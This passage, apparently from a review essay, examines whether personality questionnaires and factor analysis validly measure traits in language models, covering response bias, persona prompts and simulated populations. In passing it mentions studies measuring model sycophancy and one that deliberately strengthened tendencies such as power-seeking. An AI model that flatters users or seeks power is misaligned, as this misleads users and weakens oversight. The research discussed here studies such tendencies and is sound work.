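Peereboom and colleagues first ran a confirmatory factor analysis on the remaining data, the HEXACO-60 answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This method tests how well a factor structure specified in advance reproduces the correlations between items. The fit was mediocre for the human sample. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analysis produced impossible correlations of more than 1 between factors, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. When they then searched for factors without specifying them in advance, the largest factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Response bias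 could produce such a factor if a model leaned towards agreement in one run and disagreement in the next, because its answers to the reverse-keyed items would then rise and fall together.

The scale averages looked more sensible than the factors. Honesty-humility correlated with psychopathy at −0.57 in people, −0.24 in GPT-4 and +0.41 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who looked only at these figures might have concluded that the test worked for GPT-4.

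Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the models may not have these traits. Their data can't establish this, because factor analysis can detect a trait only if its level varies, and nothing in the experiment would be expected to change a model's honesty. They also collected 401 further responses at each of ten fixed temperatures and again found no sensible structure, which is unsurprising for repeated draws from the same weights and prompt. The experiment is good evidence that repeated runs of one model cannot replace a sample of people, but it does not test whether a model's honest behaviours vary together when its circumstances change.

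### New wordings, new orders and earlier answers

Changes in a model's scores caused by a test's wording are mainly evidence about the test. Psychologists expect two equivalent versions of a test to give the same score, a property called parallel-forms reliability. Some models produce a different personality profile when the answer options are labeled with letters instead of numbers, or when the scale runs in the opposite direction. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats this as a failure of parallel-forms reliability, because the content of the questions has not changed.

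Researchers can reduce this error by averaging over many wordings, but not by repeating one wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance of a model's outputs into parts for items, wordings and repetitions. For a single item, a simplified version is:

error variance of the average = wording variance / number of wordings + sampling variance / number of answers

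Suppose a model's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings and 0.5 between repetitions of the same wording. The mean of a thousand answers to one wording has a standard error of 0.30, almost all of it from the choice of wording. Spreading the thousand answers over 20 wordings reduces the standard error to 0.07.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured these effects with an evaluation called PERSIST, collecting more than two million responses from 25 open models. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, with the items in 250 random orders and 100 paraphrases of each item. In most experiments they set the temperature to 0, which removes random sampling as a source of variation.

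Larger models varied less, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing made the answers more variable than reordering alone did. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the prompt made these models more consistent, but it made the 19 smaller models much less consistent. Reordering mattered only when the prompt included this history, because without it the prompt for each item is the same in every order.

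When Tosato and colleagues rewrote items to suit a language model, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied as much as before. Having models reason before answering usually increased the variation, which they attribute to models producing different justifications in different runs.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. A standard deviation of 0.3 is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once has this standard deviation. If the items varied independently, the average of nine of them would have a standard deviation of only 0.1, although reordering the items may shift several answers at once. They measured how much the answers vary but not which answers vary together, so PERSIST does not test whether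 a model's items form factors.

Conversation history can create correlations that look like a trait. *CAPE* (2025) compared questionnaire items in random order with the same items grouped by trait. Grouping considerably changed the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, while two GPT models gave stable profiles in every order. When extraversion items appear in a row, a model may repeat its previous answer. The items would then correlate across runs only because the later answers repeated the first.

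Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether conversation history affects the link between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour. Three of their tasks measured risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. When a model answered questions about its intentions and then did the task in the same conversation, the correlations within each model averaged about 0.40. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations with the same settings, the link largely disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty. The link for sycophancy therefore seems to have depended on the earlier answers still being in the prompt.

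Big Five scores hardly correlated with behaviour even within a conversation. The best average correlations for these three tasks were 0.06 and 0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues take this as evidence that the Big Five are too broad to predict what a model does. However, changing the temperature, seed or system-prompt wording should barely change a model's extraversion, so we would expect a near-zero correlation within a model even if extraversion affected its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues also compare their results with human correlations of about 0.47 for specific intentions and rarely above 0.20 for broad traits, but these come mostly from differences between people.

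### Places and life events

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, varied the situation described in the prompt, using six places, including a bar and a workplace, and six life events, including marriage, divorce and job loss. Four models and two agent systems, which let a model plan and act in several steps, then answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Each trait has 12 items and a maximum score of 60.

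The scores hardly changed over five trials when the prompt described no situation, but a described life event could change them much more. After a described divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, almost a full point per item. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored up to 9.3 points higher on extraversion when the prompt described a new relationship or a marriage. The conscientiousness score of AutoGen, an agent system that used GPT-4o-mini, fell by 16 to 18 points after a described job loss or graduation.

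Yu and colleagues also report that models often react to life events more than ten times as strongly as people do, but this comparison is unreliable because their figures cannot all be on the same scale. Their table gives Claude Sonnet 4 a coefficient of 0.071 for divorce, close to the human value of 0.051, yet they also report that the model's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points.

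It is also unclear whether these shifts resemble human states. A divorced person has lived through months of events that may have changed how they behave. The model received a short description and produced answers that fit it, much as it would if given a persona. The researchers measured the effect with a questionnaire, so their results do not show that the model would also become less talkative in ordinary conversation.

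Other work suggests that models follow explicit descriptions better than implicit context. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) calls language models "state-blind". *Personas Are Not People* reports that about 72% to 74% of the variance in 26 psychological measures in a collection of Reddit posts was within people, though this share includes measurement noise. Models with persona prompts did not reproduce the changes that came with context, but context can still affect them. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), which applies Fleeson's view of traits to conversational agents, starts from findings that the same personality prompt can produce quite different behaviour in different contexts.

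### Questionnaire answers and generation probabilities

Another weakness of questionnaire items is that a model can often tell which trait they measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the probabilities the models gave to different replies to real questions. The 104 questions came from chatbot conversations and advice forums, and each had five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait if these ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' scores on that trait.

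Song and colleagues then calculated the probability of each reply under each model and ranked the Big Five by the average log-probability of their replies. These rankings agreed poorly with the questionnaires. Average agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.26 with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and 0.11 with a 10-item version, while the two questionnaires agreed with each other at 0.77. A ranking of only five traits is a crude measure, and agreement for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

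Another test was whether items for the same trait received similar scores. In the 44-item questionnaire, an item's trait explained 49% of the variance in item scores, compared with about 9% expected by chance. It explained no more of the variance in the probabilities of the replies than expected by chance.

Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variance that the trait explained fell from 49% to 24%. Much of the apparent consistency therefore seems to come from trait words that the models can recognise, but it is hard to say exactly how much, because the rewriting may also have made some items worse measures of their trait.

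The total probability of a reply depends heavily on its length and phrasing, which could hide a real tendency. The profiles still disagreed after Song and colleagues corrected for length, but a model might also express a trait in replies that were not among the five. Still, questionnaire scores alone are poor evidence of what these models tend to write to users.

The answers to a trait's items must rise and fall together to form a factor, so similar scores on those items are not enough to show that one exists.

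### What a factor analysis across situations would need

To test whether extraversion is a factor within one model, a researcher would have to keep the weights and system prompt fixed and vary the situation. The situations should come from a defined source, such as a random sample of real conversations. Otherwise the researcher could produce almost any correlation by picking the situations, as in the example of the party and the funeral. The situations also have to differ enough to change how extraverted the model is.

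The variables should be behaviours, such as how many questions the model asks the user or how often it changes the subject. If the prompt describes a party and the questionnaire asks about being lively, learned associations between the words could be enough to produce a perfect extraversion factor.

A researcher can also copy a conversation with a model at a given moment, which no psychologist can do with Ana. Measuring each behaviour in a separate copy prevents one answer from influencing the next, and repeating each measurement reduces sampling noise. With 300 situations, 40 behaviours and 20 repetitions, the study would need 240,000 answers, slightly fewer than Contreras collected. The researcher could then check whether the factors reappear in a new set of situations and whether their loadings match those from other models.

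A factor might still reflect the situations more than the model. Almost everyone is expected to be talkative and cheerful at a party, so the two traits would rise together in nearly any model that behaves appropriately. To find what is particular to one model, a researcher could give other models the same situations and subtract their average response to each from that model's response, but the result would then depend on a reference population again.

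No published study seems to have carried out such an analysis, though several come close. The closest is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, by Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026). They used prompts or further training to strengthen 24 tendencies, such as power-seeking, one at a time, and measured how the others changed. They then used factor analysis and found three clusters of tendencies that account for about half of the variance. However, their data come from altered versions of three models, not from one unaltered model in different situations.

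*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) factor-analysed themes, such as shame and fear of evaluation, in 6,275 open-ended responses and found three factors. However, the responses came from more than one model, and the themes can correlate just because they appear more often in some models' responses than in others'.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working on 12 kinds of tasks, an average of about 350 records per model. To compare the models, they removed the effects of the tasks and averaged each model's records before looking for factors. Their data might also support a proper test within a single model, which would involve keeping that model's records separate and finding which behaviours change together from task to task.

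## Variation across personas

Researchers can also change the character the model plays instead of the situation. They have one model complete a questionnaire hundreds of times, each time as a different character, such as a shy nurse or a boastful truck driver, and analyse the results as if each came from a different person. The characters differ in the traits that the questionnaire measures, so the items can correlate, which they could not do when one model repeated the test under a single prompt.

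Studies take their personas from different sources, and the results depend heavily on which source they use. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* had Llama 3.3 70B answer the 50-item test as 406 characters from media franchises, although testing people would have been ideal. Other studies use short self-descriptions, the demographic details of real survey respondents, or biographies written by a model.

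### Fifty biographies, 1,250 profiles

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known validation of the method. It tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

Every prompt began with one of 50 short biographies, such as that of a character who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Next came a test item, introduced by one of five phrases such as "Thinking about the statement", and then the answer options in one of five formats. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations, or profiles. For each profile, the model rated 419 items from a 300-item Big Five test, a 44-item Big Five test, and 11 scales for related matters such as mood, aggression and creativity.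 The researchers sent each item in a separate request and recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

In the largest instruction-tuned models, answers to items for the same trait rose and fell together closely. On the 300-item test, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.95 and 0.98 for all five traits in Flan-PaLM 540B and between 0.95 and 0.97 in GPT-4o. Base models had much lower alphas. In Llama 2 70B, alpha ranged from −0.63 to 0.07, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 in the instruction-tuned version. The high alphas are partly due to the length of the test, since with 60 items per trait, an average correlation of 0.35 between items is enough for an alpha of 0.97.

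Scores on the two Big Five tests also agreed, correlating at 0.90 on average for the same trait across the 1,250 profiles, in both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. Psychologists call this convergent validity. A good test must also distinguish each trait from the others, so Serapio-García and colleagues required the correlation for the same trait to exceed those for different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Both models passed, with gaps of 0.51 in Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.48 in GPT-4o. But these gaps imply that scores for different traits still correlated at about 0.4, ignoring the sign, whereas the Big Five correlate only weakly in people.

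Scores also related to the other scales much as they do in people. For instance, extraverted characters reported more positive moods, and agreeable ones reported less aggression. This is good evidence that a large instruction-tuned model can answer several questionnaires consistently as one character. In a further experiment, the scores predicted the personality expressed in social media posts that the models wrote. It is not yet known whether the 1,250 profiles can replace a sample of people.

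### Why the profiles are not 1,250 individuals

Each biography appears in 25 profiles that differ only in the introductory phrase and the answer format. Asking Ana to fill in the same test on 25 differently worded forms would not turn her into 25 people. A standard formula for samples of this kind gives a rough idea of how many independent respondents the profiles are worth:

effective number of respondents = 1,250 / (1 + 24 × share of variance due to the biography)

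If the biography accounts for 80% of the variance in a score, the 1,250 profiles are equivalent to about 62 independent respondents. If it accounts for half, they are equivalent to 96. A smaller share would increase this number but wouldn't help, because the rest of the variance would come from the wording of the form, which has nothing to do with personality.

Even the 50 biographies are not fully independent. Two of them describe a widow who wants to become a famous photographer, in nearly the same sentences. Most say little about personality, but a few describe it explicitly. One character is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, which should lower the scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. In a set of 50, a handful of such characters can create a noticeable correlation between two traits that comes from whoever wrote the biographies.

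The wording of the questionnaires can itself create correlations between scores. The researchers used matching answer formats for all the questionnaires, so a format that makes a model choose higher numbers could raise scores on both Big Five tests. Reverse-keyed items cancel much of this effect only if a scale has enough of them.

Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not checking the factor structure. They acknowledge that the profiles do not contain enough random variation between individuals for factor analysis, because they reused the same personas with different instructions. They were also not developing a new test. Most importantly, in their view, they scored each trait as an average of its items, so it was enough that these averages were reliable and correlated with the right things.

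That reasonably supports using the averages as summaries, but it doesn't establish whether the items form five factors. An average can be reliable even if its items belong to two correlated factors, and two questionnaires can agree because both contain the same mixture of factors.

They nevertheless ran an exploratory analysis, "with great caution", on the 13 models whose answers were suitable. They extracted five factors from the 300-item test and named each after the trait whose items loaded on it most strongly. Over 72% of the items loaded at least 0.30 on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

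They also correlated the factors with the ordinary trait scores. In GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.90 for openness but only 0.41 for extraversion, so the extraversion factor shared about 17% of its variance with the extraversion score. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, the extraversion correlation was 0.19. They report all these correlations as highly significant, but the calculation assumes 1,250 independent observations. With 50 such observations, a correlation of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.14 and could easily be due to chance.

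### Five factors in people, fewer in the models

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested the factor structure in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 100 different persona descriptions, each consisting of a few short statements such as "I am a vegan." In people, the loadings form five blocks, with high values for the items of one trait and values near zero for the rest. None of the three models produced clean blocks, whether the researchers sent each item separately or kept the earlier answers in the prompt. Only GPT-4 showed some separation between normal and reverse-keyed items.

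Sühr and colleagues then tested the five-factor model with confirmatory factor analysis. The comparative fit index equals 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Llama 2 0.32. Yet Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable for all three, and GPT-4's value of about 0.9 was higher than the human 0.87. They conclude that alpha cannot be interpreted as reliability when the factor model does not fit.

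These figures make the comparison with people look clearer than it is. GPT-4 did worse than people, but people also failed the test, scoring only 0.71 on the same index, and they answered a different questionnaire. The sample of 100 personas is also small for 60 items. With 100 independent respondents, two unrelated items will often appear to correlate at 0.1 or 0.2 by chance, which makes the groups of related items harder to distinguish. A fairer comparison would draw 100 people at random from the human sample and check how cleanly the items load on the factors. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the results for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were far worse than GPT-4's with the same number of personas.

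The two studies appear to disagree about reliability, but the length of the tests can account for most of the gap. For GPT-3.5, Sühr and colleagues report an alpha of about 0.72 with 12 items per trait. If a test becomes five times as long by adding items of the same quality, the formula is:

new alpha = 5 × 0.72 / (1 + 4 × 0.72) = 0.93

In the longer test used by Serapio-García and colleagues, the average alpha for GPT-3.5 across the five traits is also 0.93. The models may therefore have behaved in much the same way in both studies. The researchers differ in how much they think a high alpha proves without a clear factor structure.

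### Hobbies or demographics

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) kept the models and items the same and changed the kind of persona. The researchers gave 150 generic personas to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each made of four or five random self-descriptions from the same collection as the 50 biographies. They also wrote 1,000 demographic personas from real people's answers to a British survey, including details such as age, sex, occupation, income and number of children.

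With generic personas, alpha was at least 0.70 on all 13 scales in GPT-4 and on 11 in GPT-3.5. With demographic personas, it reached that level on only four scales in GPT-4 and three in GPT-3.5. In the five-factor model, the loadings for GPT-4's generic personas were similar to human ones, except for neuroticism, where all but one were below 0.40. For GPT-4's demographic personas, the analysis produced no solution.

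A lack of variation between the demographic personas could explain much of this drop in alpha. Petrov and colleagues point out that age and income are weak predictors of extraversion, so a model has little basis for giving these personas very different levels of it. The low alphas are therefore only weak evidence that the models fail to represent traits, though they do provide good evidence that the apparent quality of the test depends on who writes the personas.

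A factor model's good fit can also be misleading. For GPT-3.5's demographic personas, two of the three fit measures were about as good as for people, although most of the loadings were below 0.50. When items hardly correlate, there is little for the factors to explain, and even a poor factor model leaves only small errors.

### Newer models and simulated populations

The newest model in these three studies, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. More recent models seem to reproduce the Big Five much better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines simulated versions of people in four newer models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus. A network method grouped the items of a Big Five questionnaire without using their trait labels. In all four models, it put "Is talkative" with the reverse-keyed "Is reserved", and "Does a thorough job" with "Can be somewhat careless". Items such as these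 returned to the same group in at least 99% of repeated analyses on resampled data.

The failure to find clean groups of items may therefore have been a weakness of older models. But better results do not make the personas a better substitute for people. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas to match answers to a questionnaire, and some of the personas closely mirrored its items. Extraversion scores on that questionnaire then correlated above 0.94 with those on a different test. If a persona already says that the character enjoys meeting new people, a high correlation mainly shows that the model has understood the description.

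Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, repeated a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives, which led to the six traits of the HEXACO model. The 2025 study replaced the people with 310 characters played by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote the characters' biographies, with occupations distributed as in the census for England and Wales.

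They compared solutions with five to twelve factors and preferred the ten-factor solution, which had the highest average alpha (0.73). Several factors resembled HEXACO traits, such as honesty-humility and extraversion. Emotionality split into three factors, one of which contrasted "womanly" and "feminine" with "gentlemanlike" and "masculine".

The choice of ten factors is doubtful, because some factors in the smaller solutions had alphas as low as −0.56. One would expect negative alphas if the researchers had not reversed the adjectives with negative loadings before adding up the answers. The ten-factor solution fits this explanation, since the three factors whose main adjectives nearly all loaded in the same direction had alphas above 0.9, and those with mixed loadings had lower alphas. If the adjectives were not reversed, the comparison favoured factors with loadings in one direction and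 is weak evidence of how many dimensions the answers had.

The second population Mercer and colleagues tested had less varied occupations, including 20 architects and 20 entrepreneurs, and GPT-4 had given the characters only mild faults, such as bad time management. This time a solution with eight factors had the highest average alpha, and the honesty factor, the strongest in the first population, disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the biographies. GPT-4's weights were the same for both populations, so whether it appeared to have an honesty factor depended on whether the population included enough dishonest characters.

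They also had GPT-4 and three other models answer a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire as the characters in the first population. The table shows how strongly the questionnaire scores correlated with the characters' scores on the closest of GPT-4's adjective factors. It omits the sign of each correlation, which depends on how the factor is named.

| Trait | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phi-4 | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
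|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Emotionality | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Openness | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

GPT-4's adjective ratings predicted Claude's questionnaire scores almost as well as they predicted GPT-4's own. Phi-4's similar results are weaker evidence, because its developers trained it partly on GPT-4's outputs. Mercer and colleagues treat the agreement as a sign that the personality profiles are robust. But if two companies' models give a character the same score, the score describes the character and reveals hardly anything about how the models differ.

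### Characters without individual quirks

Two people with the same age, job and values still differ in many ways. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of this variation remains when a language model plays the people. Their sample was 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each received 31 facts about every respondent, including 21 answers about personal values. The models then answered 15 other questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion, each in a separate request. These questions measure attitudes rather than Big Five traits, but whether models preserve this variation also matters for personality questionnaires.

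The 31 facts predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the person being simulated. Repeated runs of GPT-5-mini did not restore the missing variation, since the differences between them amounted to 12% of the variance that the facts left unexplained in people.

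Correlations between questions are inflated when a persona's profile predicts too much of a model's answers. Suppose the predictable parts of two answers correlate at 0.8 and the rest is uncorrelated. If the predictable part makes up 20% of each answer's variance, as in people, the answers correlate at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it makes up 70%, they correlate at 0.56. A model could therefore reproduce how profiles relate to attitudes correctly and still produce correlations more than three times as strong as those in people.

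Suchecki and Florès summarise the result as a number of effective dimensions. For 15 questions, this number would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if they were all perfectly correlated. It was 9.7 for people and 5.0 and 5.3 for the models. By the usual formula for this measure, the typical correlation between two questions, ignoring the sign, was about 0.20 in people and 0.37 in the models. Petrov and colleagues also found stronger correlations among the Big Five in simulated answers than in human ones. A factor analysis of personas may therefore find clearer factors than one of real people, just because the personas have fewer quirks.

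Adding more detail to the personas may not help. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity while it answered questions as different characters. In one model with 72 billion parameters, the average internal distance between characters fell from 14.4 when the prompt gave only age and gender to below 6 when it also described details such as education, decision style and background. The researchers report that longer prompts alone do not explain this. Internal distance does not directly measure differences in behaviour, but they also found that detailed customer profiles predicted people's responses less accurately than age and gender did (53% compared with 62%).

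### Knowledge about people

A novelist could fill in a personality questionnaire for each of the hundreds of characters in their books. Factor analysis might well find the Big Five in the answers, because the novelist knows that talkative people tend to be sociable and careless people tend to be late. The factors would describe the novelist's beliefs about people, but would not show whether the novelist talks more when feeling more sociable.

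The same objection applies to a language model that plays many personas. Correlations across personas may show what the model has learned about how traits go together in people rather than how its own dispositions are organised. Cutler and Condon's results suggest that a model could learn part of the Big Five pattern from trait words alone.

A simple equation shows why the model's own tendencies are hard to see in such data:

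answer of a character to an item = answer that fits the character, as the model sees it + the model's own lean on that item + error

If the lean is the same for every character, it changes the average answer but not the correlations. A model that makes all its characters half a point more agreeable would produce the same factors as one that does not. Suchecki and Florès include such a constant shift in their account of how models answer. The assumption is only approximate, since a model may soften a cruel character more than a kind one.

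There is good evidence that models lean towards certain answers whatever persona they are given. All 310 characters in the census-based population gave the same answer for seven adjectives, including "murderous" and "sadistic". In the less varied population, this happened with 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "untrustworthy", probably because developers train models to avoid such behaviour. Mercer and colleagues had to leave these words out of the factor analysis, which removed the answers that revealed most about GPT-4 itself. Petrov and colleagues also found that models were less accurate at reproducing the scores of real respondents who were less agreeable, less conscientious or more neurotic, as one would expect if models lean towards desirable answers.

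The best evidence that a model has learned how traits go together comes from its internal activity. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with people's impressions of fictional characters. Psychologists call people's ideas about which traits belong together "implicit personality theory". The human data came from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers rated characters on scales such as "cowardly – brave". For every pair of scales, the researchers calculated how strongly the ratings correlated across about 2,000 characters.

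They then built a matching table from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, in four steps:

1. For each end of a scale, the prompt told the model to be a character known for that trait and described a situation in which the trait would matter.
2. The model wrote up to 150 replies, and another model removed those that did not clearly express the trait.
3. The researchers recorded 3,584 numbers from one of the model's layers during each reply and averaged them. Subtracting the average for one end of the scale from the average for the other gave a direction in the model's internal activity.
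4. They correlated the directions for every pair of scales.

The two tables covered 385 scales, or 73,920 pairs of scales, and correlated at 0.77. Removing pairs that people treat as near-synonyms reduced this to 0.71. The correlation was weaker but still present without the famous names in the prompts, which could have supplied some of the human pattern. On the 220 scales that allowed the comparison, it was 0.78 with the names and 0.64 with prompts that named only the trait. The model's directions varied mainly along two dimensions, intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had earlier found in human impressions.

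The directions also worked on text that the model had not written. Geng and colleagues fed it quotations from 256 other characters and compared its internal activity with the directions. For the scales on which the two tables agreed best, the resulting profiles correlated with human ratings at a median of 0.40. The model apparently uses similar representations to recognise a trait in someone else's words and to express it when playing a role. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, because a representation that covers both Michael Corleone and a cheerful tutor is knowledge about characters in general.

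Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. It covers one small model, and a matching pattern does not prove that these directions influence what the model writes. The human table also records impressions of invented people, which may be tidier than the behaviour of real ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model contains a human-like map of traits, but does not show whether the model's behaviour without a persona follows the same map.

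### The default assistant as one more persona

Defenders of the method can reply that the default assistant is itself a persona. A base model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone. Instruction tuning then trains it to write consistently as one character, a helpful assistant. If that character comes from the same learned space as the nurse and the truck driver, the model's knowledge about characters is not separate from its own dispositions. The model would produce the assistant's friendliness the same way it produces any other character's.

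The reply is plausible, but some evidence counts against a simple version of it. Ye and colleagues report that values from training and values requested in a prompt depend on partly different components of a model. Training may also have given the assistant habits that no human character has, such as adding a disclaimer to medical answers regardless of its mood.

If the reply is correct, the assistant is a member of the population of personas, as Ana is a member of the population of adults. That could justify comparing the assistant with the other personas and saying, for example, that it is more agreeable than 90% of them. But it would not show that traits that vary together across personas also vary together within the assistant. Friendly characters may be more talkative than unfriendly ones even if the assistant is no more talkative in the conversations in which it is friendliest.

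To test the reply, a researcher would first have to estimate loadings from a large set of independently written personas, using behaviour in conversations instead of questionnaire answers. The researcher would then remove the persona instruction and observe the same behaviours in the default assistant across a random sample of real conversations. If the assistant's behaviours varied together from one conversation to the next, with loadings in the same proportions, the structure found across personas would also describe the assistant. An unusual average for the assistant would not refute this, because a character can be talkative and unfriendly even if talkative characters are usually friendly.

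The most useful behaviours to test would be those for which the two accounts make different predictions. Suppose that confident characters apologise less than hesitant ones, but developers have trained the assistant to apologise whenever a user points out a mistake. If the assistant still apologises less when it expresses more confidence, across conversations of the same kind, that supports the reply. If the two behaviours are unrelated, the assistant's apologies are a separate habit, and the correlation across personas does not hold for the character that most users meet. Conversations can differ in ways that affect both behaviours, so a stronger test would change the assistant's confidence directly and check whether its apologies change too.

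## Variation across a population of models

Researchers can also give a questionnaire to many models in their default state and count each model as one respondent. This is R-technique with models in place of people. Unlike personas played by a single model, these respondents differ because the models themselves differ.

### Trait and response bias in 56 models

Sühr and colleagues had already noticed that models often agree with both a statement and its opposite, for example that they are introverted and that they are extraverted. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much this kind of response bias contributes to the differences between models. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, and compared the answers with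 those of 20,993 people. They sent each item in a separate request at temperature 0, so every model gave one answer per item.

Their equation for an answer on a scale from 1 to 5 includes a term for bias:

answer of respondent *i* to item *j* = 3 + direction of item *j* × (trait level of respondent *i* − 3) + bias of respondent *i* + error

The direction is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A positive bias is a lean towards the high end of the scale. Averaging over many items removes most of the error. Before any reverse-scoring, this leaves:

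average answer to ordinary items = trait level + bias

average answer to reverse-keyed items = 6 − trait level + bias

Suppose a model averages 3.6 on the ordinary neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, so it agrees slightly with statements about both worrying and staying calm. Half the difference between the averages is 0.1, which added to the midpoint of 3 gives a trait level of 3.1. Half their sum is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the bias is 0.5. A person who averages 4.0 and 2.2 has a trait level of 3.9 and a bias of 0.1.

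Meyer and colleagues then correlated the two averages across respondents. Differences in trait level move the averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, the correlation *r* is:

*r* = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

Solving this for the share of the variance that comes from bias gives:

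bias share = (1 + *r*) / 2

For neuroticism, *r* was −0.82 in people, which gives a bias share of (1 − 0.82) / 2, or 9%. In the models it was +0.68, which gives (1 + 0.68) / 2, or 84%. The other four traits show the same contrast:

| Trait | *r* in people | Bias share in people | *r* in models | Bias share in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 13.5% | +0.73 | 86.5% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 13% | +0.64 | 82% |
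| Extraversion | −0.75 | 12.5% | +0.81 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 15.5% | +0.61 | 80.5% |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 9% | +0.68 | 84% |

These shares are imprecise because there are only 56 models. The 95% confidence interval for the neuroticism correlation runs from 0.51 to 0.80, which corresponds to a bias share between about 76% and 90%. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the correlation to 0.59 and the share to about 80%. The exact shares also depend on the assumption that trait and bias are unrelated. The conclusion that bias varies more than the trait is safer than any of the percentages, because it follows from the sign of the correlation, which doesn't depend on that assumption.

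Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the bias comes from training models to please users, because that training should make them all lean towards agreement. They also found that a model's bias is fairly stable within a questionnaire. The bias is therefore a lasting difference between models, but not the one a neuroticism scale is supposed to measure.

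Among the open models, larger ones had only slightly less bias, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion. But there were only ten proprietary models, including three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, which is too few to estimate how much the best models differ in their traits.

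### How bias affects scores and reliability

The shares in the table describe raw answers. Researchers usually report scores, and reverse-scoring removes part of the bias from them:

score = trait level + (1 − 2 × share of reverse-keyed items) × bias

The neuroticism scale has 33 ordinary and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a tenth of the bias remains in the score, with a hundredth of its original variance. If bias accounts for 84% of the variance in the raw averages and the trait for 16%, bias accounts for about 5% of the variance in the scores. The paper's title is therefore too strong for a questionnaire as balanced as this one. On a scale without reverse-keyed items, bias would still account for 84% of the variance.

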